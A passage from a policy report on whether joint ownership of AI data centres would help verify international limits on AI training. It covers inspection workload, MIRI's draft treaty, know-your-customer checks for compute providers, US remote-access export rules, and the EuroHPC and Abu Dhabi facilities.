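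This assumes that a large site is as easy to search as a small one, although it holds ten times as many chips. If it is ten times as hard to search, the daily chance falls to 0.5 per cent and the chance over 50 days is only about 22 per cent, slightly worse than with 60 sites. If it is three times as hard, the chance over 50 days is about 57 per cent. Concentrating the chips therefore helps only to the extent that the work of checking depends on the number of sites rather than the number of chips.

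Some of the inspection work depends on the number of sites. Inspectors have to travel to each one, study its plans, watch its entrances and meter its main power cable, and this work does not take ten times as long at a site ten times as big. But counting chips, sealing them and supervising repairs take longer when there are more chips. The work of re-running declared training depends on the amount of computation, so repeating 4 per cent of a run takes the same work whether the original run used one building or ten.

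Merging sites often doesn't make random sampling more likely to catch a cheat. With the network tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues, if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks would very probably find a false one at a site of any size. But a forbidden job of a given size accounts for a smaller share of the records at a larger site. If a site where one record in 1,000 is false merges with nine honest sites of equal size, the share falls to one in 10,000, and 3,200 checks have only a 27 per cent chance of finding a false record. Dividing the same 3,200 checks equally among the ten original sites also gives a 27 per cent chance. The merger makes detection more likely only if the cheat also runs a larger forbidden job.

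Where concentrating compute at fewer sites saves inspection work, hiring more inspectors could achieve the same result. Giving each of 60 sites 50 days would take 3,000 inspector-days instead of 300. At an invented cost of $2,000 a day, the extra 2,700 days would cost $5.4 million, a small fraction of the price of a large data centre. But there may be too few skilled inspectors whom both sides accept, and a host may restrict visits for reasons other than cost. Having fewer sites would help with both problems.

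But joint ownership does not automatically reduce the number of sites, any more than it did with enrichment plants. If a joint facility opens while 60 national sites keep running, inspectors have 61 sites to visit. States that share data centres may also each want one at home, as Urenco's partners did. Scher and Thiergart also expect chips to be easier to track if fewer countries have them, because fewer governments then have to cooperate. However, their example of how to limit the number of countries is export controls rather than joint ownership.

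### MIRI's plan for monitored sites

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues drafted a treaty that shows how much governments could do without changing who owns the chips. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans, which they believe could cause human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and monitor runs above 10²² FLOP.

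Each member country would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into sites declared to a common technical body. The country would give the body a register of its chips and their locations, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the body had arranged for someone to certify its destruction. If a country's chips were spread over too many sites to monitor, the body could require it to use fewer sites.

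Scher and colleagues say that governments need not take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors and instruments would monitor the sites continuously, and if that did not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off. Any training run above the lower limit would also need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Foreign governments would therefore have a veto over how the chips are used, which is one of the main powers co-owners might hope to get from their shares.

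Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found that only this one required gathering chips into monitored sites. They see another benefit in gathering them, since an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. None of the eight proposals involves joint ownership, but they deliberately left out proposals that deal only with institutions.

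Persuading governments to accept MIRI's plan would be extremely hard. It asks the United States to stop training leading models and to admit Chinese inspectors, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The plan bars nearly all sites from doing large training runs, a rule that is easier to check than the rules at most joint facilities would be. Inspectors can require slow connections between groups of chips at these sites, whereas a facility built to train leading models needs fast ones.

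Smaller countries might also prefer joint ownership because it would give them a vote. In MIRI's draft, only the United States and China would initially sit on the governing council, although they could admit others.

Even so, a government that would let rivals own a third of its largest data centres would probably also let them inspect those sites. MIRI's rules would also apply to every other large site in the country. Scher and colleagues think that chips with secure monitoring built in could eventually remove the need to gather chips together, and they estimate that developing those features would take two to five years.

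### Why pooled resources count as verifiable

In the Oxford study, Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool AI resources as verifiable today, unlike rules on computation. This seems to give joint ownership much stronger support, and could be taken to mean that states can avoid years of work on verification by sharing their data centres.

They argue that states that pool resources create an institution to manage them, and that such institutions usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the contributions. They mention the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951 to put coal and steel, two strategically important industries, under common rules.

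But checking computations is harder than tracing contributions. Suppose three states each contribute 30,000 chips and $1 billion to a shared site. They can already verify that 90,000 chips arrived and that the money went on salaries and electricity. They would find it much harder to establish whether someone trained a model on forbidden data there last month. Harack and colleagues treat rules on AI development inside a pooled project as a form of regulation, which they rate as unverifiable today.

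Partners could largely avoid this problem by running a single project together. If they jointly write the code and choose every job, they know what the machines are doing. But each partner then learns how to build the model. If they instead rent the chips to companies, or each use their own share separately, every user has to prove to the others how it is using its chips, and the site needs the same instruments as a national one.

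Countries outside even a common project would still need inspectors of their own, unless they were willing to trust the partners' account.

### The neutral data centre

The trusted cluster for re-running samples of training is the one shared facility that a national site could hardly replace, because it must handle one side's secret model and the other side's secret tests. Harack and colleagues propose using what they call a neutral mutually verified data centre for this. An international institution or a third country would control it, and it would preferably be somewhere not closely aligned with either side.

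Both sides would check the hardware and help guard the building, and normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory without asking the other, in case someone attacked the site to steal secrets. A centre used only for verification could operate without an outside network connection.

Such a centre was a tenth the size of the site it checked in the earlier worked example. Harack and colleagues expect the centre to give its host little political power, especially if there are several in different countries. They think construction could plausibly begin immediately, but warn that there are no publicly known robust solutions to the security problems, and that mutual checking would make those problems harder. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared computing infrastructure "a tall order".

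The neutral data centre needs joint control more than joint ownership. A neutral government could own the building outright, as long as both sides had to approve everything that went in or out. The data centre might therefore not count as a joint facility in the sense used here.

Putting the training itself in a large neutral site would be far more ambitious. Harack and colleagues see four advantages. Inspectors could test a model on machines in the same building, so the model would never have to leave. The site would be "somewhat more trustworthy" to other states than one run by the country under inspection. There would be fewer sites to monitor. Countries would also have a reason to stay in the agreement, because leaving would mean losing the compute they had placed on neutral territory. Countries could move their compute there gradually and in step with one another.

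Most of these advantages do not depend on shared ownership. A national site could have a jointly guarded room for testing models, though the host's police would control everything outside it. Governments can reduce the number of sites by treaty. How much a partner would lose by leaving depends on where the chips are, and a single company could own chips on neutral territory. The extra trust is harder to reproduce without shared ownership. It probably comes from the partners' control over who enters the building and what the machines run, and ownership is one way to get that control.

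### Owners who profit from the site

Partners may have a financial reason to overlook violations. If a joint facility as large as New Carlisle rented out its 700,000 H100-equivalents at an illustrative $2 an hour each, it would earn about $34 million a day. If inspectors wanted to shut the site for a week because they suspected a tenant, a partner with a third of the shares would stand to lose nearly $80 million in revenue. The owner of a national site has the same reason to object, but only a jointly owned site would rely on its owners to detect violations.

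How partners would behave is hard to predict, and Urenco's record is mixed. The Dutch government insisted on stricter terms for the sale to Brazil even though Urenco stood to profit, but it also said Urenco was obliged to help with Britain's submarine fuel. Governments that fear one another's AI programmes might care much more about a violation than about lost rent.

Inspection would be safer if it did not rely on the owners to police themselves. Urenco's treaty partly achieves this by leaving prices to the managers and safeguards to a committee of governments. A joint data centre would need inspectors whose employment did not depend on its income and who could stop a suspicious computing job without a shareholder vote. Inspectors at a national site would need the same independence.

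### The tenants' secrets

Companies that train models at a joint facility may worry that its owners will learn their trade secrets. A similar fear led the American pharmaceutical industry to lobby against a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets.

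Tenants have more reason to worry at a joint facility than at an inspected national site. Inspectors can work from an agreed list of what they may see, but the partners' staff work at a joint facility every day, may have keys and passwords, and may come from countries whose companies compete with the tenant. Harack and colleagues report that experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities. Help from an insider would presumably make such an attack easier.

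The operator could reduce the danger by using confidential computing, which hides a tenant's data even from the people running the machines. It could also use sensors that detect tampering with the hardware but reveal nothing about the computation, and require staff from two countries to be present whenever anyone opened a server. Companies would probably insist on such measures before training a valuable model there.

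However, the same measures would remove much of the advantage of foreign staff. An engineer who cannot see a tenant's code or data learns little more about a training run than an inspector with a power meter and a list of hashes. The engineer might still notice an unexplained delivery, a new cable or a door that is now kept locked.

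## Would joint ownership make customer checks easier?

The owners of a joint facility can decide who becomes a customer, even if its staff can't see what customers compute. Any cloud company can do the same at its own sites, so joint ownership would help only if governments screening customers jointly identify some who should be refused but whom separate providers would miss.

### How a customer check works

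In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to check their largest customers, roughly as banks check account holders. They suggested initially setting the threshold for checks, measured in FLOP, at the level of the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same month as Egan and Heim's paper, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

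A customer that wants more compute than the threshold first has to prove its identity. It gives the provider its registration papers, registered address, tax number and a list of directors, and the provider checks these against government registers.

The provider then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. Egan and Heim borrow the definition from American banking rules, which cover anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of a company or has substantial control over it. If five people each own 20 per cent of a start-up, none of them meets the ownership test. If one of them chooses the directors and gives the orders, that person still counts as a beneficial owner, but the provider can't learn this from a list of shareholders.

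The customer also describes what the compute is for and names anyone it will sublet to. Under the 2025 plan for Abilene, the site's owner would have had to trace the arrangement through Oracle and Microsoft to identify OpenAI as the actual user.

Measuring the size of the job is easier, because providers already bill by the chip-hour. An H100 can do at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a customer with 20,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which here would come on days 29 and 46. The provider would cut off a customer that had not passed the check by day 58. This count overstates the size of the training run, because chips rarely work at full speed and customers also use them for experiments. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final run.

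Finally, the provider compares the customer with a government profile of high-risk customers. Warning signs include a sanctions listing, unclear funding, strong ties to a "country of concern", and a request for far more compute than leading models need. The provider reports any match, refuses service where the law requires it, and keeps a record of its decision.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a later paper by Egan, Heim and others, examines how far providers can trust the information they hold. Customers can fake many of their personal details, including billing and internet addresses. They can also disguise their power use and network traffic, though this probably reduces performance. They can hardly falsify how many chips they rented or how many hours they used them. Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data. They therefore have much better information about how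 much computing a customer does than about who is behind the customer or what it is making.

### What has become law

The United States has not adopted the general scheme. The National Law Review reported that in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and the customers' beneficial owners, using the same 25 per cent test. According to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, providers would also have had to report customers that trained large AI models, and the department could have blocked or restricted accounts it thought might be used for cyberattacks. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The rule was still only a proposal in the March 2025 copy summarised in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and it seems to have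 gone no further.

Customer checks have instead entered American law through export controls on chips. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip exports to China on condition that the buyer run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. The United States was therefore relying on companies in a rival country to run the checks. After further guidance in June, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners, because the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies wherever they operate.

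These rules covered chips but largely left out rented computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 the Commerce Department had not treated renting out computing capacity as an export. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in another country.

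A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant compute to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that later start serving such companies also need a licence, and they have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

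Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. At full speed, these would need more than four years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. But the rule also depends on where the customer's parent company is based, so a French or Indian customer of the same size can pass the check regardless of what it plans to train.

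Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote access to chips directly rather than through their export. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress at the end of July. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

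The European Union's AI Act also attaches extra duties to models trained with a lot of compute, but it places them on the company that develops the model. Unlike a check by the company that rents out the machines, this approach relies on the developer to report itself.

### One customer, five providers

Suppose five countries each require providers to report any customer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that secretly needs exactly that much buys 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from one provider in each country. Each purchase is too small to trigger a report or even the 50 per cent warning. Each national regulator could go through its own provider's books and find nothing wrong.

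Developers generally prefer one large cluster, but this developer can use the five providers in turn. It rents about 11,600 H100s from the first for 20 days, saves the unfinished model, and continues training it at the second. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, each provider earns about $11 million. Egan and Heim point out that orders of this size usually go through a sales team, so somebody at each company would know about the customer, but not about the other four providers.

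American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting their deposits across accounts or days to avoid the report. This is called structuring and is now a crime. A similar law for compute might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it would do less to deter one whose own government wanted the training run kept secret.

A lower threshold makes splitting harder. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would need more than ten providers. The American rule of November 2026 sets a much lower limit. If the developer were Chinese, each of its five jobs would use about 15 times the number of chips allowed without a licence, so a provider with chips covered by the rule would need one. The US government could then spot the split in the licence applications. Countries could apply a similarly low limit to all customers, but they would then have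 to check many companies that are nowhere near training a leading model.

The developer could also go to a country that doesn't check at all. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that strict rules in one country may drive away customers, especially those with something to hide, and that some governments may keep their rules loose to attract business.

### One admission desk

If all five sites belonged to one joint facility, the same staff would review the developer's five applications and could see that they added up to 10²⁶ FLOP. Staff from several countries could also check their own company registers and ask their own governments about an applicant, which would help when a company in one country belongs to a trust in another. The host government would also find it harder to get a favoured customer through the checks.

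The owners could refuse a customer or stop its job under the rental contract. Any cloud company can do this, but foreign governments cannot force it to. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that even the US government would need new legal powers to make American providers halt a training run.

The partners could also agree in advance on whom to serve, as Urenco's Joint Committee does for enriched uranium. This would be difficult for rivals, because the "country of concern" in Egan and Heim's profile is chiefly China, and a Chinese partner would be unlikely to accept a list that treated its own companies as suspects. Rivals would have to use neutral grounds for refusal, such as false statements, hidden funding or skipped safety tests. Allies could agree on more grounds, but a rival outside the group would learn only that the allies approved of one another's customers.

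American export rules would also give the United States a say, whether or not it owned a share. A joint facility in Singapore or Malaysia would now probably need an American licence to obtain advanced chips, because the November rule also covers exports to those two countries, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer has an American parent. A joint facility with such chips, wherever it was, would also need a licence to provide significant compute to a Chinese company. In this respect the United States already has the kind of veto that partners might seek through ownership.

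Each additional partner with a veto makes an applicant more likely to be rejected. If each partner independently objected to 5 per cent of applicants, three partners would turn away 14 per cent and ten partners 40 per cent. Some objections would be about security, but a partner might also want to protect a national company from a competitor or retaliate in an unrelated trade dispute. Two partners might approve each other's doubtful customers as a favour. The treaty could require written reasons and set a deadline. Majority voting would prevent most deadlocks, but a government might not stay in a partnership that could outvote it on a customer it believed to be dangerous.

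A bigger weakness is that the desk sees only the compute that customers buy from the joint facility. If the developer bought a fifth of its compute there and the rest from four national providers, the desk would see 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and admit the developer. To prevent this, the facility would have to host every large job or exchange records with everyone else who rents out chips.

Customer checks would miss many of the largest users of compute because they own their chips. Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent, would face checks that Google would not face when training a model on its own chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes applying the same duties to in-house use, but the company would then be checking itself. The paper warns of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, and also where a provider has a close partnership with the developer. Its suggested remedies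 include outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and licences for compute providers.

Joint ownership could help here if a treaty moved all the largest training runs to joint sites, because Google would then have to apply like everyone else. That is a lot to ask of a company that has already paid for its own chips. Governments could get much of the same information by requiring Google to declare its large runs to inspectors.

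### A shared register

National providers could close the gap in the five-provider example by entering their large jobs in a common register. Each entry would list the customer, its beneficial owners and the compute used. Suppose providers had to enter every job above 10²⁵ FLOP, and governments received an alert when a customer's total reached 10²⁶. The developer's five entries would set off the alert without any government having to buy a share in a data centre. The register might also stay fairly small, since Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it.

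Egan and Heim want providers to share information for this purpose, but competition law may prevent this. Rival companies that tell each other about their customers could be suspected of dividing up the market. American regulators have accepted that companies share information about cyber threats, and Egan and Heim ask them to issue similar guidance for compute.

Providers could compare customer lists without showing them to each other by using private set intersection. In a common version, one provider turns each customer's tax number into another number, h, and raises it to a secret power, a. The other provider does the same with its own list and its own secret power, b. They swap the resulting numbers, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Because (hᵃ)ᵇ equals (hᵇ)ᵃ, a customer on both lists ends up with the same number on each. The providers do the arithmetic in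 a number system where nobody can feasibly work backwards, so the customers they don't share stay hidden. They would need an extended version to add up each shared customer's compute.

Matching works only if the customer gives the same identity everywhere. If the developer set up five shell companies, each with a different front man as owner, the lists would show no match. A joint facility's customer checks would have the same weakness, although experienced staff who saw all five applications might notice a shared address or similar wording.

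A provider could also leave a customer out of the register, perhaps because its government told it to. Inspectors could look for missing entries by comparing the chip-hours in the register with the total available at the site. A site with 100,000 H100s has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. If its entries add up to 1.8 million, the operator has to show that small jobs, repairs and idle time account for the other 600,000. Checking this requires access that inspectors would need at a national site anyway. At a joint facility the partners could make the comparison themselves, but countries outside the partnership would still want inspectors to do it.

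The United States could probably assemble much of a register by itself, because its law reaches American companies abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, with data up to 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value, and 56 per cent by value among projects with a reported AI use. The developer's five providers in five countries might therefore all be subject to American law. The percentages are rough estimates, because they use investment as a stand-in for compute and the researchers could not identify any operator for 36 per cent of the value. A register kept by the American government would also not reassure the Chinese government, so a register meant for verification would have to be open to both governments.

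Governments already cooperate against money laundering without jointly owning banks. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards and publishes lists of countries that fail to apply them. The Egmont Group links 166 national units that share financial intelligence. Egan and Heim would like an organisation similar to the Task Force for compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests withholding advanced chips as a possible penalty for countries that don't take part. That would work only while the United States and its allies control the supply of those chips.

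Banking rules have also been expensive and slow to take effect. Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion on compliance in 2022, although compute has far fewer providers to supervise. American banks largely ignored their reporting duty from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Shell companies remained a problem for decades afterward. A compute register could easily start just as slowly, and a secret training run needs only a few months.

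Even so, a register suits the five-provider case better than a joint facility, because it can cover every provider that takes part. The joint facility's advantage is that foreign colleagues can see whether its own entries in the register are honest.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A customer's file is sensitive even without any code or data in it. If a developer has booked 100,000 chips for three months, a competitor who sees the booking can guess when the developer's next model will be ready and roughly how large it will be. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the file also contains the home addresses and identity numbers of the customer's owners.

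*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that European privacy law protects individuals much more strictly than companies, which makes it easier to share a company's usage figures. But beneficial owners are individuals, so the stricter protection applies to them, and Europe's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Customers may also worry that governments will use the files for spying. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to open at least 42,000 accounts.

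Providers could reduce these risks by reporting a customer only when they had good reason to suspect a violation. *Governing Through the Cloud* also suggests that they report to the customer's home government, which would then share some of the information with its partners. That seems workable between the United States and Europe, but it has a flaw between the United States and China, because the home government may itself be hiding the run.

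*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes anonymous usage reports, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. This could help show that a register is complete, but because the auditor learns nothing else about the work, it could not show that two jobs belong to the same customer.

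A customer of a joint facility would have to show its plans to several governments, some of which might own or favour its competitors. The partners could limit this by leaving the checks to a small staff bound to secrecy, who would tell the governments only that an applicant had passed. But a government can't sensibly veto an applicant it knows nothing about, so the partners would have to give up either some of their control over customers or some of the customers' secrecy. National providers, by contrast, could use private set intersection and share a customer's file only when that customer appeared on more than one provider's list.

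## What do today's shared compute facilities show?

European governments already screen the users of computers they own together. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers, has put 12 machines into service, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Emirati and American companies are building a much larger AI site in Abu Dhabi.

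When no treaty requires inspections, partners in these facilities mostly ask to see whether they are getting the machine time they paid for. None of the facilities was built to verify an agreement, so they cannot show whether joint ownership would expose a violation.

### Europe's shared supercomputers

LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, is one of the most international of these machines. EuroHPC paid about half of its cost, and Finland and ten other countries, including Norway and Switzerland, paid the rest. CSC, a company owned by the Finnish state and universities, runs it. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has fewer partners. EuroHPC paid half of its cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the other half.

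According to 2021 slides from the Swedish competence centre ENCCS, EuroHPC owns or co-owns each machine, and a computing centre in the host country operates it. The EU gets machine time in proportion to the money it contributed, which is about 35 per cent of the smaller machines and up to half of larger ones such as LUMI. IT4Innovations, the Czech centre that runs the Karolina supercomputer, reserves 35 per cent of it for projects that apply through EuroHPC (*Gain access to European supercomputers including Karolina*).

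Under the rules in EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, researchers from universities, public bodies and companies can use the EU's share if they work in an EU country or in one associated with certain EU programmes. EuroHPC therefore knows where an applicant is, but a bank would want to know much more about who is behind the applicant. Applicants must also propose a project, so EuroHPC has at least a statement of what the computing is for.

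Users can also ask a support team to help optimise their code. The specialists have to read some of the code to do this, so they probably learn more about the computation than any of the machine's owners do, but a user with something to hide would not ask for their help.

A co-owner's rights are more limited. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft for a machine in Greece that EuroHPC and the Greek side would co-own, makes the Greek host solely responsible for the staff, so a partner has none of its own people operating the machine unless the host hires them. The host reports to EuroHPC on agreed performance indicators, tells it about incidents that affect users, and supplies any other information it needs for its duties. The agreement also has clauses on audits, on-the-spot visits and accounting for machine time.

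These rights mainly protect the EU's money, though similar ones would be useful to an arms inspector. The draft defines both fraud and irregularity in terms of harm to the EU's or EuroHPC's financial interests. If a research group spent its computing hours on a forbidden AI model instead of the project it had proposed, the accounts would show no discrepancy.

The draft also requires the host to keep the shared machine functionally separate from its national computers, and physically separate where possible. This would help an inspector by making clear which chips the shared records cover. It also means that the partners' rights cover only the shared machine, even if the host has another one in the next room.

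JUPITER is large enough to show why the division of time matters. EuroHPC puts its capacity at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of top speed, the whole machine would need about 120 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which President Biden's order required a report. Germany could do the same run in about 240 days on its own half, without using any of the EU's time. Germany has shown no sign of wanting to do this, and a project that filled half of a public supercomputer for eight months would be hard to keep quiet because users and staff would notice it. But they would notice it just as easily if Germany owned the whole machine.

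### The planned gigafactories

The EU now wants much larger sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. According to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, even the most advanced existing public sites will be able to develop "mainly middle-range AI models".

The regulation gives the EU two ways to support a gigafactory. It can pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment and own that part of it for at least five years, or it can promise to buy machine time worth the same amount. Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution, and a private consortium pays for everything else. The EU and the countries receive machine time in proportion to what they paid. If both pay 17 per cent, they get about a third of the time between them, and the consortium can sell the rest.

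In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, where it plans to buy computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that public authorities will therefore be guaranteed customers and will not pay to build the sites. The EU will own none of the machines, but a gigafactory could still be a joint facility in the sense used here, because some consortia may include companies or public bodies from several countries.

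Even so, the EU will have considerable control over who uses them. Each site will have a public governance body, made up of the European Commission and the countries that fund the site. The consortium will need the body's approval before giving access to a customer from outside the EU who might raise security concerns. It will also need approval to change the site's ultimate owner, move critical equipment out of the EU or significantly change the site's purpose. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) adds that the body will regularly monitor what types of users the site has and how the operator screens them. If the body finds the screening too weak, it can suggest further measures.

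The body has these powers whether the EU owns 17 per cent of the chips or only buys time on them. This is fairly strong evidence that governments can get a veto over customers without owning the site. Such a veto is easier to arrange inside the EU, where governments already share a legal system and a court, than it would be between the United States and China.

The rules on large cloud companies show that a governance body can have a veto and still not know what a facility's chips are used for. A gigafactory may take on a company such as Microsoft or Google as an "anchor customer", which rents a large block of chips and resells the computing to its own clients. The screening rules also cover those clients, so they would address chains of tenants like the one planned at Abilene. But the cloud company may keep control of how it runs its block, and the services it sells there need not meet the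 conditions on EU control. If it rents 20,000 chips to a start-up, the governance body can find out who the start-up is, but would probably need the cloud company's help to learn what the start-up is training.

The host must also send EuroHPC's governing board an audit report by 31 January each year, with data on how the EU's machine time was used in the previous year. At the 17 per cent ceiling, these data cover about a sixth of the machine's time. A job that ran in January 2029 might not be reported until January 2030. Since a large training run takes a few months, a regulator who relied on the yearly data would often learn of one only after it had finished.

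The gigafactory rules do include one check that resembles an arms inspection. EuroHPC has to accept a technical audit before a site opens and another after it expands. The audits are meant to ensure that the public gets the computing it is paying for, but a chip count for a treaty could use a similar procedure. The count would have to be repeated, because an audit at opening cannot show what the owner installs or removes later.

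Inspectors from outside the EU would face a further obstacle, because a site shared by allies can be as closed to their rivals as a national one. The tender requires the operator to keep data on the site's activities, including logs and telemetry (automatic readings from the equipment), inaccessible to ineligible foreign countries. An American or Chinese inspector would want to see this data. The EU could make an exception for a treaty, but it would first have to amend rules that it wrote to keep foreign governments out.

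The gigafactories will not reduce the number of places to inspect either. EuroHPC expects them to stand in at least seven countries, and a single gigafactory may have sites in several. For example, a consortium could put 75,000 chips in one country and 50,000 in another, and the two sites would count as one large gigafactory. Each country has to help pay for the gigafactory on its own territory, which may explain why each wants one.

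None of the AI gigafactories exists yet. EuroHPC originally asked for bids by 12 November 2026, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that none had come in and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. EuroHPC later gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, while the deadline for the large sites was still 3 December at that point. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some countries needed more time to approve their budgets. The winners will have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating.

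### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The Emirati and American governments announced their AI campus during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The plan was for five gigawatts, starting with a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

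The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The project's American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The campus would not count as a joint facility in this report, because one state's company leads it and nearly all the partners come from one other country. But it is the best current example of companies from one country running a very large AI site in another.

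Under the terms, the Emirates got access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. In return, Reuters reports, they agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

The US government therefore has two ways to learn about the site without owning shares in it. It can demand reports as a condition of supplying chips, and it can question the American companies that operate the machines under the 2025 plan. If G42 acted only as a landlord, it could learn less than those companies, although it would still see the site's power readings and control who enters.

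This may well be enough to reassure the American government that Chinese companies are not using the campus, but it would not reassure China, which the deal was partly designed to exclude.

Construction has finished on the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, and the operators can now start testing the equipment. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) both reported this on 8 December. After Iranian attacks on data centres in the region, officials have been considering spreading the rest of the project over several sites and putting some of it underground or inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. If the redesign goes ahead, inspectors would have more sites to visit, and some would be harder to see by satellite.

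### Sharing without a common site

Some partners work together without sharing a building. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes a project in which the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol will work on federated learning. In this method, each computing centre trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the model's weights. The centres combine the changes and repeat the process.

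The article recommends this method because no country has to give up control of its data or its machines. That is a drawback for verification. Each partner sees the common model improve and ends up with a copy, but it cannot see what data the others used or what else their chips were doing.

The EU has a more promising idea for widening access. It may give some of its gigafactory time free to European projects that win an open competition, on condition that they make their models widely available. Outsiders could then test the finished model for dangerous abilities without the security measures needed to test a secret model. They would still have to trust that the developer had not kept back a more capable version. Because the condition comes with the free time, a national computing centre could impose the same one on its own users.

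### How the shared sites compare in size

The shared public machines are tiny compared with those of the leading AI companies. LUMI has nearly 12,000 AMD chips, each with about 39 per cent of an H100's peak speed, so it equals about 4,600 H100s. The table's figure for Abu Dhabi is a rough estimate that assumes the campus gets as much computing out of each megawatt as New Carlisle does.

| Site | Who owns or leads it | Who runs the machines | H100-equivalents |
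|---|---|---|---|
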